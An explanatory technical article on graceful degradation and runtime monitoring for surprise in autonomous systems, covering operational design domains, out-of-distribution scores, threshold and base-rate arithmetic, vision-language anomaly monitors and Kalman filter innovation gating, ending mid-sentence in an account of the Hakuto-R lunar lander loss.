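# Graceful degradation and monitoring for surprise in autonomous systems

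## Why autonomous systems leave their design envelope

Graceful degradation means giving up functions in a planned order so that the most important ones survive a fault or an unfamiliar situation. Monitoring for surprise means checking a machine while it runs to detect when events stop matching its designers' assumptions. Engineers use the two together in autonomous systems, which are vehicles, robots, spacecraft and software that act with little or no human supervision. These systems need both because they now work in places like public roads, where strangers and bad weather can't be kept out as they can in a factory cell.

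On 6 November 2026 a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reached a traffic break on a San Francisco freeway. Two police cars were weaving across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, a common manoeuvre in California, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*. The taxi tried to pass, but officers blocked it with their patrol cars and it then stayed back with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. This could have happened without any fault in the taxi. Such a system routinely encounters police cars and open lanes, but it may not correctly interpret a police car zigzagging in front of an open lane.

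### The envelope and its written description

The design envelope of a system is the set of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. Developers of automated vehicles specify the envelope as an operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions, such as road types and weather, in which the vehicle may operate. The vehicle's safety guarantees apply only inside the ODD, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. In a complex environment, it is hard to tell when a vehicle has left its ODD.

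A vehicle can also encounter situations it cannot handle while well inside its ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the detector may never learn that sign if it appears in only a few training images. The detector may also miss a sign because of the training settings its developers chose, regardless of what the images contained. The limits of the ODD are therefore different from the limits of the system's competence. A car can check some of the ODD's limits with a map and a rain sensor, but it has no similarly simple way to check the limits of its competence.

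A surprise is an event or condition that contradicts what the system, or the argument for its safety, assumed. Unlike an ordinary software bug, where the engineers knew what to build and failed to build it, a surprise means that a requirement was missing or the environment contained something they did not know about. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on measuring self-driving safety, draws this distinction and treats a surprise as a defect in the description of the operational design domain (ODD). An unknown unknown is a situation that nobody listed during design or testing, and designers often discover one through a surprise.

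### How ISO 21448 sorts scenarios

The car industry addresses such cases in ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published its first full edition. An older series, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of the vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers cars that do something dangerous even though all their parts work as built. The cause may be a gap in the specification, or sensing and planning that are too weak for the situation. ISO calls either shortfall a functional insufficiency, and it calls whatever in the scene brings it out a triggering condition.

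In ISO's model, harm occurs only if a triggering condition activates the insufficiency, the vehicle behaves hazardously, there is someone or something to hit, and nobody regains control in time. If the traffic break was the trigger on the freeway, the attempt to pass was the hazardous behaviour, and the officers provided the control.

The standard then divides all scenarios by two questions: whether the developers know of the scenario, and whether it is hazardous.

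| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Madala and Do's *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* summarises the goal as enlarging Area 1 (known and safe scenarios) while shrinking Area 2 (known and unsafe) and Area 3 (unknown and unsafe). A scenario usually moves from Area 3 to Area 1 in two steps. Suppose that no one at a company has thought of traffic breaks and that its cars would drive through them. This scenario starts in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 when a test drive, a simulation or a public video reveals the problem, and to Area 1 when engineers change the software and show that the change works. Restricting the vehicle, for example by keeping it off freeways, reduces its exposure but does not make it more competent. Area 4 contains unknown scenarios that the vehicle would handle safely, since a learned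 model can respond correctly to things its engineers never considered.

The diagram's main weakness is that it has no scale. Nobody can count the scenarios in Area 3. Madala and Do accept that developers cannot identify every unknown. They read ISO 21448 and UL 4600 (a standard for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) as requiring only evidence that unknowns are rare and a mechanism for collecting them as they turn up.

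Madala and Do also ask to whom a scenario is unknown, which the four areas leave open. A detector may recognise a pedestrian in one video frame and lose the same pedestrian in the next. Or a laser scanner may pick up the pedestrian while the software, which ranks cameras above the scanner, discards the reading. Madala and Do call these unknown knowns because the information was already in the machine. This helps people who build monitors, since a second component can find the disagreement by comparing frames or sensors. In another of their examples, a runtime monitor (a component that checks the system while it operates) flags that a model is uncertain about its input. The car still cannot identify the object, but it has detected the uncertainty, which makes the object a known unknown.

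### Breakage, change and omission

A system can leave its envelope because a component breaks, because the world changes, or because the designers' description was incomplete to begin with.

Breakage is the most familiar cause. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, and a software module that supplies a temperature in Celsius to a system expecting Fahrenheit. In each case, the surroundings are ordinary but the system perceives them wrongly. Engineers have long dealt with such faults by duplicating parts, running self-tests and comparing readings.

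Changes in the world can push conditions beyond what the designers allowed for, even when the equipment is working properly. Rain or fog may be heavier than anyone anticipated, or snow may fall in a city where developers left it out of the training data because it was so unlikely. Waymo reported such a case in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross.

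Omission is harder to see because nothing has broken or changed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described how its cars came to drive past stopped school buses. The company had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car waiting for a bus could calculate that it was in the way and start moving again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Stopping for school buses and keeping out of their way are both good rules, but the design seems to have lacked a sound way to handle conflicts between them.

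Context-dependent combinations of ordinary things are a large part of the problem. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares two stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then go. If a road worker is holding a pole with the same sign on it, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but Koopman argues that such combinations add enormously to the number of cases a car must handle.

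These causes overlap. Rain heavier than the design maximum is both a change in the weather and an omission by whoever chose the maximum. ISO concedes that one could treat functional insufficiencies as a kind of systematic fault. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A spare computer helps when the first one fails, but if both run the same software, built on the same incomplete description, the spare will make the same mistake at the same moment, and every self-test will pass.

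### Stopping, carrying on or doing less

Engineers had three ways to handle faults long before robotaxis. A fail-safe design responds to a fault by going to a harmless state and staying there, as when a train's air brakes clamp on after the brake pipe loses pressure. A fail-operational design keeps performing a necessary function after the fault, as an airliner does when one of several flight-control computers fails. Graceful degradation gives up part of the service to protect the rest. For example, a car that loses its long-range sensor might leave the freeway, drive slowly on side streets and take no new passengers.

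Whether a system can respond to trouble by stopping or must keep operating depends on whether a harmless state exists and how far away it is. A train can usually stop on its track, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car in the fast lane must first cross several lanes of traffic. Even a car that always responds to trouble by stopping therefore needs steering, brakes and some perception to keep working until it reaches a safe place to stop. ISO defines fallback as the behaviour that takes over when the normal one can no longer continue. Under this definition, the driver or the automation either goes on driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state.

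All three designs were developed to handle faults, where the designer has a fairly good idea of what still works. In a surprise, the steering, brakes and computers may all be working while the interpretation that guides them is wrong, so it is unclear which function to give up. A planned sequence of reductions also offers no further steps when events exceed the plan, which is why the safety researcher David Woods uses a separate term, graceful extensibility, for a system's ability to extend its capacity by drawing on further resources.

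### The heavy tail

Koopman's heavy-tail argument is that repeatedly driving a system and fixing the surprises it encounters may never make it acceptably safe. Whether it does depends on how often each kind of surprise occurs, which can't be determined from the total number of surprises.

Imagine two fleets. The first faces a thousand kinds of surprise and meets each kind once per 10 million miles on average. The second faces a million kinds and meets each once per 10 billion miles. Both meet one surprise per 10,000 miles:

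1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1/10,000

If every surprise is equally harmful, the two fleets are equally risky on the day of launch. After engineers fix the thousand most common kinds of surprise in each, the first fleet has none left, while the second still has 999,000 kinds and 99.9% of its original risk.

The same thing appears if engineers can fix only what test driving turns up. Suppose that a kind of surprise arrives at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance that it has not yet appeared after T miles is e^(−λT). If engineers permanently fix every kind they have seen, the expected rate of surprises that remains is the sum, over all kinds, of λ·e^(−λT). For the two fleets this gives:

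| Test miles | First fleet: risk remaining | Second fleet: risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | less than 0.01% | 99% |
| 1 billion | practically none | 90% |

In slides for a NASA workshop on autonomy, Koopman (2018) compared two hypothetical fleets that each have an unsafe surprise every million miles on average. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each met once per 100 million miles, and the second faces 100,000 kinds, each met once per 100 billion miles. In a billion miles of testing, the first fleet would meet each kind about ten times. The second would meet only 1% of its kinds, and fixing all of those would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

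These are thought experiments, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in the slides. Real roads surely mix common surprises with rare ones, so early testing brings large gains before progress slows. The arithmetic also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. A good repair may remove many. For example, teaching a car to defer to any police vehicle that is controlling traffic would deal with a whole family of scenarios. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of Koopman's position paper, acknowledges that generalising from observed cases to classes of unusual situations will help. But new kinds of surprise keep appearing, and a repair can fail. Koopman suspects, though he says he is speculating, that bad behaviour is harder to train out of software that learns the whole driving task end to end.

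Developers can partly measure how heavy the tail is in practice. They can track how often surprises arrive without listing the ones still to come, much as software teams have for decades used the rate of newly found bugs to estimate how many are left. They can also check how many surprises are repeats. After 100 million miles, each imaginary fleet has logged about 10,000 surprises. In the first fleet nearly all are repeats of familiar kinds, while in the second about 99% are of a kind that has occurred only once. A high share of one-offs is a sign that most of the risk is still unseen. That share depends on how analysts define a kind, though, and if they file every incident under a broad category such as "unusual traffic control", the tail will look thinner than it is.

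### From noticing to correcting

If the distribution of rare situations is at all heavy-tailed, a vehicle will keep encountering situations that engineers have not addressed, and its safety will depend partly on how it responds. Koopman asks for two responses to every such encounter, one by the vehicle on the road and one by its engineers. Together, these responses involve six functions in sequence: notice, decide, reduce, get help, report, and correct.

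The system must first detect that the situation is unfamiliar or that events have departed from prediction. It must then decide whether to change its behaviour, and how. If so, it reduces what it is doing by slowing down, shedding functions, passing control to a simpler controller or stopping. If it cannot manage alone, it gets help, usually from a person. Afterwards, someone has to report what happened, including near misses and harmless oddities, and engineers have to correct the design, the operational design domain (ODD) or the safety argument.

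The early links matter most, because a car that doesn't detect a problem will not slow down or call anyone. Koopman considers detection far from solved, because learned models tend to be over-confident on inputs they have not learned. Detection is also not enough on its own. The cars in the flooded-lane recall detected the water and slowed, but failed in what they did next. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. In it, Waymo said the software either failed to recognise the zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. A better detector would help only with the first of these causes.

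## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An autonomous system can check its sensor data for problems before acting on it, using two kinds of monitor. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares measured conditions, such as rain, speed and map coverage, with the limits that the developers declared, and it can enforce only those limits. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor scores how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Because it doesn't rely on declared limits, it can react to situations that nobody foresaw, but its alarms are much harder to interpret.

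### Checking the declared limits

An ODD monitor is usually a set of rules. A truck's monitor might require rain below 10 millimetres an hour, a speed below 90 kilometres an hour and a road that its map covers. If any of these conditions isn't met, the monitor raises an alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers can verify and certify this type of monitor, which is rarely possible for a learned one.

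Driving conditions are difficult to measure. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, sorts them into six layers: the road network, fixed infrastructure such as traffic lights, temporary changes such as cones, other traffic, weather, and the availability of maps and communications. Sun treats the first three as fixed from one day to the next, so a map can supply them. This is risky for temporary changes, because a road crew can close a lane an hour after the last map update, and a monitor that relies on the map will miss the closure.

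*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) examines automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The safety argument needs separate claims that the truck measures each condition correctly and that it compares the measurements with its limits correctly. A further claim can cover whether an alarm leads to a safe stop. Comparing snowfall with a limit is trivial once the truck has measured it correctly, but a truck that underestimates snowfall will keep driving in conditions it wasn't designed for. The paper therefore suggests tracking how often the trucks miss snowfall. This would be a safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds.

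When a vehicle leaves its ODD undetected, there may be no visible effect at first. In an example from *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a vehicle outside its ODD can still drive but can no longer carry out the manoeuvre that would bring it to a safe stop. If something else then fails, whether the vehicle can stop safely may depend on chance. According to the paper, a vehicle near a limit may also cross it many times without detecting it. If rain hovers around 10 millimetres an hour, a simple rule with its limit at that rate will switch on and off repeatedly. A common engineering remedy is to use two limits, so that the truck leaves its normal mode at 10 millimetres and returns only after the rain has stayed below 7 for several minutes.

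### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

An OOD monitor gets its limits from the training data, because nobody can write a sensible limit for each of the millions of numbers in a camera image. Some monitors check simple image properties, such as brightness. Many others use a neural network's features, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer.

One widely used score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest known class:

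D(x) = min over c of √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

Here z is the list of features for input x, and μ_c is the average list for the training examples of class c, such as trucks. S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse expresses the distance in units of typical variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that differs from the average by 3 in only the first feature has a distance of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, which is common. An input that differs by 3 in only the second has a distance of 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6, which almost no training example would reach if the features follow a bell curve.

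The energy score uses the network's outputs. A classifier gives each class k a raw score f_k(x), and the energy combines them:

E(x) = −T · ln Σ_k exp(f_k(x) / T)

Engineers often set the constant T to 1. Familiar inputs tend to produce at least one high raw score and therefore a low energy, so a high energy is a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

The energy contains information that the classifier's ordinary confidence leaves out. For example, a network that classifies vehicles as trucks, buses or trams might give one image the raw scores 10, 2 and 1, and another the scores 2, −6 and −7. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between the scores. These are the same for both images, so the network's confidence in "truck" is 99.95% each time. The energies, however, are about −10 and −2. The second image's score is much higher for "truck"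 than for "bus" or "tram", but it provides little evidence that the object is a truck at all.

Hodge and colleagues list dozens of other scores in their 2025 survey. Some estimate how densely the training data cover the region around an input. Others measure how poorly a second network, trained to reconstruct normal inputs, reconstructs the new one. The survey describes one comparison of five scores in which the simplest, the highest softmax probability, did best overall, though no score was best across all datasets and models. It also distinguishes detectors built into the monitored model from detectors wrapped around it. A built-in detector needs less computation, but its performance depends closely on the model it is supposed to check.

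### Thresholds and base rates

To turn a score into an alarm, engineers must choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms.

Suppose a monitor gives each minute of driving a score. In normal minutes, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In minutes outside the design envelope, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is still 1. Only 1 minute in 10,000 is outside the envelope.

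| Threshold | Normal minutes with a false alarm | Outside minutes caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 95% | 0.9% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% | 8% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 61% | 38% |

The second row looks like a good monitor, since it catches 95% of the outside minutes and falsely alarms in only 1% of the normal ones. But a million minutes of driving contain 100 outside minutes and 999,900 normal ones. The monitor catches 95 of the 100 and raises 9,999 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are right is:

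95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

When the thing to detect is very rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones, which is known as the base-rate effect. A car that drives ten hours a day would have about six false alarms a day and a correct one every two and a half weeks.

The value of such a monitor depends on how the car responds to an alarm. There are about 105 false alarms for every correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if it does more than 105 times as much good after a correct alarm as it does harm after a false one. Easing off the accelerator for a few seconds might meet that standard, but stopping in a freeway lane almost certainly would not. A designer can therefore set a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping.

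Waiting for a second alarm may also help, but false alarms usually aren't independent. A billboard that sets off the monitor in one frame will set it off again in the next. Two false alarms in a row are therefore usually more common than the 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases expected if they were independent.

Summary statistics can hide all this. In the example, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct in 99.99% of minutes. Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, which summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds, but a car has to run at particular ones. Hodge and colleagues argue that in a safety-critical system, keeping missed detections low matters more than a high value on that measure, though too many false alarms would slow the system down and make its operators distrust it. They advise engineers to require a stated false-alarm rate at a stated detection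 rate, because nobody can test a requirement for "a robust OOD detector".

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Real scores rarely follow a bell curve. Conformal calibration sets the threshold without assuming any particular curve. Engineers first choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α. They then collect n inputs from normal operation that they did not use in training, score each one, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

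With 999 calibration inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the 990th score becomes the threshold. If a new normal input comes from the same conditions as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It sets off an alarm only if its score is in the top ten, which has a 1% chance. This works for any score, including a Mahalanobis distance or an energy, and for any distribution of the data.

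The guarantee covers the average false-alarm rate across all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With 999 inputs and a 1% target, a particular threshold will usually produce a false-alarm rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. A target of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so thousands of frames from one drive provide much less information than the same number from separate drives. If the engineers calibrate in summer, the false-alarm rate can rise well above the target in winter, when the roads look different.

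Conformal calibration does not limit how many novel inputs the monitor misses, because it uses only scores from normal inputs. If the score were a random number unrelated to the image, calibration would still hold the false-alarm rate to 1%, but the monitor would miss 99% of novel inputs. To estimate misses, engineers need examples of novel inputs, and the estimate applies to novel inputs similar to those examples. Hodge and colleagues found that measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples the evaluators pick, and that fields other than image analysis lack standard baselines and datasets. Robot designers can use similar conformal methods to decide when a machine should ask a person for help, but these methods also require calibration data that match the data the robot encounters in use.

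### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on the task of finding the runway in an image from a landing aircraft. Their ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside a standard approach cone, for instance between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees. Their OOD monitor measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images.

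The remaining monitor checked the runway detector's internal features. During preparation, the researchers recorded these features for correct detections, sorted them into groups and drew a box around the range of values in each group. In operation, the monitor rejected any detection whose features fell outside every box. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring because it is meant to find inputs that the particular model gets wrong. They would also put Mahalanobis and energy scores in this category, although most researchers describe them as OOD scores. An alarm based on a model's internal features may mean that the input is unusual or that the model has processed an ordinary input incorrectly.

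The researchers trained a small object detector on synthetic images from Google Earth Studio, keeping only the 7,868 of 12,212 training images that lay inside the approach cone. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training, and counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images. The last column is the number of errors caught divided by the total number of rejections.

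| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected images that the detector had handled correctly, which made up 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains. But the detector was wrong on 20% of images, so about 20% of randomly rejected images would also be errors, and the last column shows that the ODD and OOD monitors did barely better than that. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly informative about errors on these images.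 Predicting errors is not the main purpose of an ODD monitor, however, since the developers have made no promise about the detector outside the cone, even if it happens to be right there.

The OOD monitor rejected 19% of the test images in total, which also shows that the actual rejection rate can differ from the intended one. The paper gives 1% as an example cutoff for extreme values. Cutting 1% at both ends of all four properties would reject at most 8% of images like those in training, but the test images showed new runways, and some came from outside the cone.

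In a second experiment, the researchers damaged the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise. The ODD monitor could not detect this damage because the recorded position and angle of the aircraft stayed the same. The OOD monitor caught every error under the heaviest noise, where the detector failed on 82% of images. But it also rejected nearly every image under the mildest noise, when the detector was still right 68% of the time. Under medium frosted blur, the detector failed on 39% of images, but the OOD monitor caught errors on only 6%.

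The model-scope monitor, the best of the three on ordinary images, caught errors on only 5% of images under the heaviest noise. Noise that disturbs the detector also disturbs the features that this monitor uses. The monitor also checks the objects that the detector reports, so it may have had nothing to check when noise hid the runway completely. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out plainly abnormal images first, then checking the model's internals. They accept a high rejection rate for damaged images, which they consider rare, but conclude that the monitors still reject too much good data for use in safety-critical systems.

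### Harmless oddities and dangerous familiar things

An unfamiliar input can be safe. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, its neural network may become highly uncertain, although ceiling colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions. A general-purpose score counts every departure from the training data, whether or not it matters to the task. The survey therefore favours monitors that ignore irrelevant features and criticises researchers who use "in distribution" to mean "safe".

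The opposite mistake, treating an unfamiliar input as familiar, is more dangerous. It can happen when two things have very different meanings but share the textures and shapes that a network has learned to use, which the survey calls the feature gap. This gap is one reason detectors do better on very different inputs than on similar ones, such as an unknown road sign that closely resembles a known one. Making a detector more sensitive to small differences in meaning can also make it less robust to noise and changes of scene.

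Familiar objects in a strange arrangement, which researchers call semantic anomalies, are particularly hard to detect. An object detector treats the stop sign held by Koopman's road worker just like one on a fixed pole. The stop-sign class gets a high raw score, the energy is low and the features lie close to the average for stop signs, so the monitor doesn't flag it. A monitor that scores the whole image is more likely to flag it, but the worker and the sign fill only a small part of an otherwise ordinary street scene. Other semantic anomalies include traffic lights carried as cargo on a truck and brake lights shown on a video billboard. Some hazards don't show in the image at all, such as a sheet of clear ice that changes only how the car responds to its brakes.

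### Vision-language models as monitors

Recognising a semantic anomaly requires some understanding of the scene, so researchers have begun to test vision-language models as monitors. These models are trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture, using facts from their training such as that trucks carry cargo and billboards show pictures. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) proposes a layered method for real driving data. The model acts as a separate safety net because systems that turn sensor data directly into steering commands are too opaque to verify. Hodge and colleagues mention an older image-and-text model that detected more than 90% of unfamiliar images close to its known classes. However, it needed the names of the outlier classes, which nobody can supply for inputs they did not anticipate.

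In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model could run fast enough for a car. They asked Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an Nvidia model for robotics, to label scenes as normal or anomalous. They cut the time per judgement from about 25 seconds to half a second by storing the model's weights at lower precision and computing attention more efficiently. They argue that this is fast enough for a monitor running beside the driving system, since anomalous situations develop over seconds.

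Accuracy was a bigger problem. On video clips made for practising the British driving-theory test, the best version caught 51 of 66 hazards, or 77%. It also raised false alarms in 84 of 180 normal cases, so only 38% of its alarms were right. The test contained far more hazards than real driving does. If the same rates held on a road where 1 minute in 10,000 was anomalous, about one alarm in 6,000 would be right. (The counts add up to 246 cases, although the text speaks of 224 clips.)

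Runwal and colleagues wanted at least 80% of alarms to be correct and at least 90% of hazards to be caught. They report meeting the first goal with 82.8%, but that figure comes from still images of damaged roads. Since 79% of those images showed damage, a monitor that flagged every image would have scored 79%. On video, a more compressed version of the model caught only 7 of the 66 hazards. Its overall accuracy was still higher than the best version's, 69% against 60%, because it seldom raised an alarm. Runwal and colleagues rule out that version for video and say that no version should be the only safety layer.

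A car should drive past a stop sign painted on a billboard rather than brake for it, so the strangeness of the scene cannot show whether the car is behaving correctly. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), from the same New York group, later had a model watch the early part of a clip and state whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. In a second step, the model compared this answer with what the car went on to do.

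On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% when the model judged the video in one step, but it also falsely flagged more of the correct actions (12%, up from 7%). The comparison itself was almost always right, so the main difficulty seems to be working out what the scene requires. In a variant of the test with a published breakdown, the model caught 65 of 70 cases where the car reacted to something harmless. It caught only 19 of 40 where the car failed to react to a real hazard, which are usually the cases that hurt people.

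These figures probably overstate the method's performance, because Adejumo and colleagues chose the wording of one important instruction by testing more than 30 versions on the same clips. They acknowledge that the results need confirmation on new scenarios. The variant with the breakdown took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, and a car on a freeway travels about 1.4 kilometres in that time. Because of such delays, some designs pair a fast monitor with a slower language model.

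The researchers also trained the model further on their own clips. It then reached 94% accuracy on new clips of scenario types included in that training, but only about 73% on other types. A monitor for unfamiliar situations will mostly have to work on scenario types that were not in its training.

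## Detecting when predictions and events disagree

A monitor can also compare each measurement with what the system predicted a moment earlier. This catches readings that look ordinary but are implausible given what came just before. For example, a monitor that checks only whether a car's speed is within the normal range will accept a reading of 50 kilometres an hour, even if the car was standing still half a second ago and cannot be going that fast. The difference between a measurement and its prediction is called a residual. An unusually large residual means that the sensor, the prediction or the machine is not working as the designers assumed.

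Some residuals show that a command has not had its expected effect. If a car's computer commands a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and the car slows at only 1, the residual is 3, and the road may be icy. Other residuals come from comparing sensors. Two altimeters with independent errors of about 60 metres each typically differ by about 85 metres (√(60² + 60²)). A difference of 500 metres suggests that at least one is wrong, but doesn't show which. A third sensor allows a majority vote, though the majority can be wrong too, for example when two cameras blinded by fog outvote a working laser scanner.

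A monitor can also count how often a detector changes its answer about the same object, as in the flickering detections that Madala and Do describe, without identifying the cause. Suppose a detector recognises a sign in 95% of frames, with independent errors. Its answer then changes in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of consecutive frame pairs, or about once a second at ten frames a second, so the alarm threshold has to be well above that. Counting changes won't detect a detector that is consistently wrong, and it fails if other software smooths the labels before they reach the monitor.

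All these monitors need a source of predictions. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of anomalies in real drone flights, distinguishes detectors that use a mathematical model of the machine, use rules written by experts, or learn normal behaviour from data. A rule can be as simple as "altitude cannot be negative". In 2016, the European Space Agency lost a Mars lander whose software lacked that rule.

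### The innovation test

Spacecraft, aircraft and robots often estimate their position and motion with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines predictions with measurements. The filter stores an estimate x of the machine's state, such as its altitude and speed, and a covariance matrix P, which describes how large the errors in that estimate are likely to be. For each new measurement z, it does the following:

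1. It moves the estimate forward in time with the equations of motion and enlarges P, because predicting adds uncertainty.
2. It calculates the measurement that the sensor should give, Hx, where the matrix H converts the state into the sensor's units.
3. It subtracts this from the actual measurement. The result is the innovation, ν = z − Hx.
4. It calculates the innovation covariance, S = HPHᵀ + R, which describes how large the innovation should normally be. R is the covariance of the sensor's own noise.
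5. It calculates the squared normalised innovation, d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν, and compares it with a limit called a gate.
6. If d² is inside the gate, it corrects the estimate by Kν, where K = PHᵀS⁻¹. Otherwise it ignores the measurement.

d² is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the prediction error. If the model is right and the errors are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in the measurement. When the measurement is a single number, 99% of d² values fall below 6.63, so a 99% gate accepts readings within about 2.6 standard deviations of the prediction.

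Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) note in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, that dozens of early space missions and well over a hundred Space Shuttle flights used Kalman filters without a failure ever being attributed to the filter. Most readings that a filter rejects really are bad, but rejection is dangerous in the rare case where the reading is right and the prediction is wrong.

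### A true reading outside the gate

Suppose a lander's filter predicts an altitude of 2,000 metres above the ground. The prediction has a typical error of 80 metres and the altimeter has one of 60 metres, so S = 80² + 60² = 10,000, and the standard deviation is 100 metres. The lander then crosses the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by 3,000 metres, and the altimeter correctly reads 5,000 metres.

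ν = 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000

d² = 3,000² ÷ 100² = 900

The gate is 6.63, so the filter discards the reading. Under the model, a reading 30 standard deviations from the prediction would almost never occur. But the altimeter is right, and the error comes from the model's assumption that the ground stays level.

The test measures only the size of the disagreement, so it would give the same 900 whether the altimeter had broken or the altitude estimate had drifted. Engineers decide separately, before the flight, to attribute the disagreement to the sensor.

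After the rejection, the estimate stays about 3,000 metres too low, so the filter rejects the next reading as well. It will accept altimeter readings again only when the standard deviation of the innovation has grown to 3,000 ÷ 2.576 = 1,165 metres. If that growth comes from an uncertainty of 1 metre per second in the lander's speed, it takes about 19 minutes, which may be longer than the rest of the descent.

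A long run of rejections is informative because a healthy filter rejects only about one good reading in a hundred, but the system has to count them to detect the run. *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems* (2025) describes a lightweight, memoryless screen for anomalous measurements. This suits a spacecraft with little computing power, but a memoryless screen on its own cannot distinguish a long run of rejections from a single one.

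The same test can reveal a surprise or hide it, depending on what the software does after rejecting a reading. If a rejection starts a counter, a comparison with other sensors or a more cautious mode, the system can find out what is wrong. If the software only discards the reading, it may lose the best evidence that its estimate is wrong.

### Hakuto-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander in much this way on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. According to ispace (2023), the lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres. SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing that the lander estimated its altitude with an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, and that this estimate had come to agree with the readings of a laser rangefinder. Then the lander passed over the rim of Atlas Crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the measured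 altitude rose sharply.

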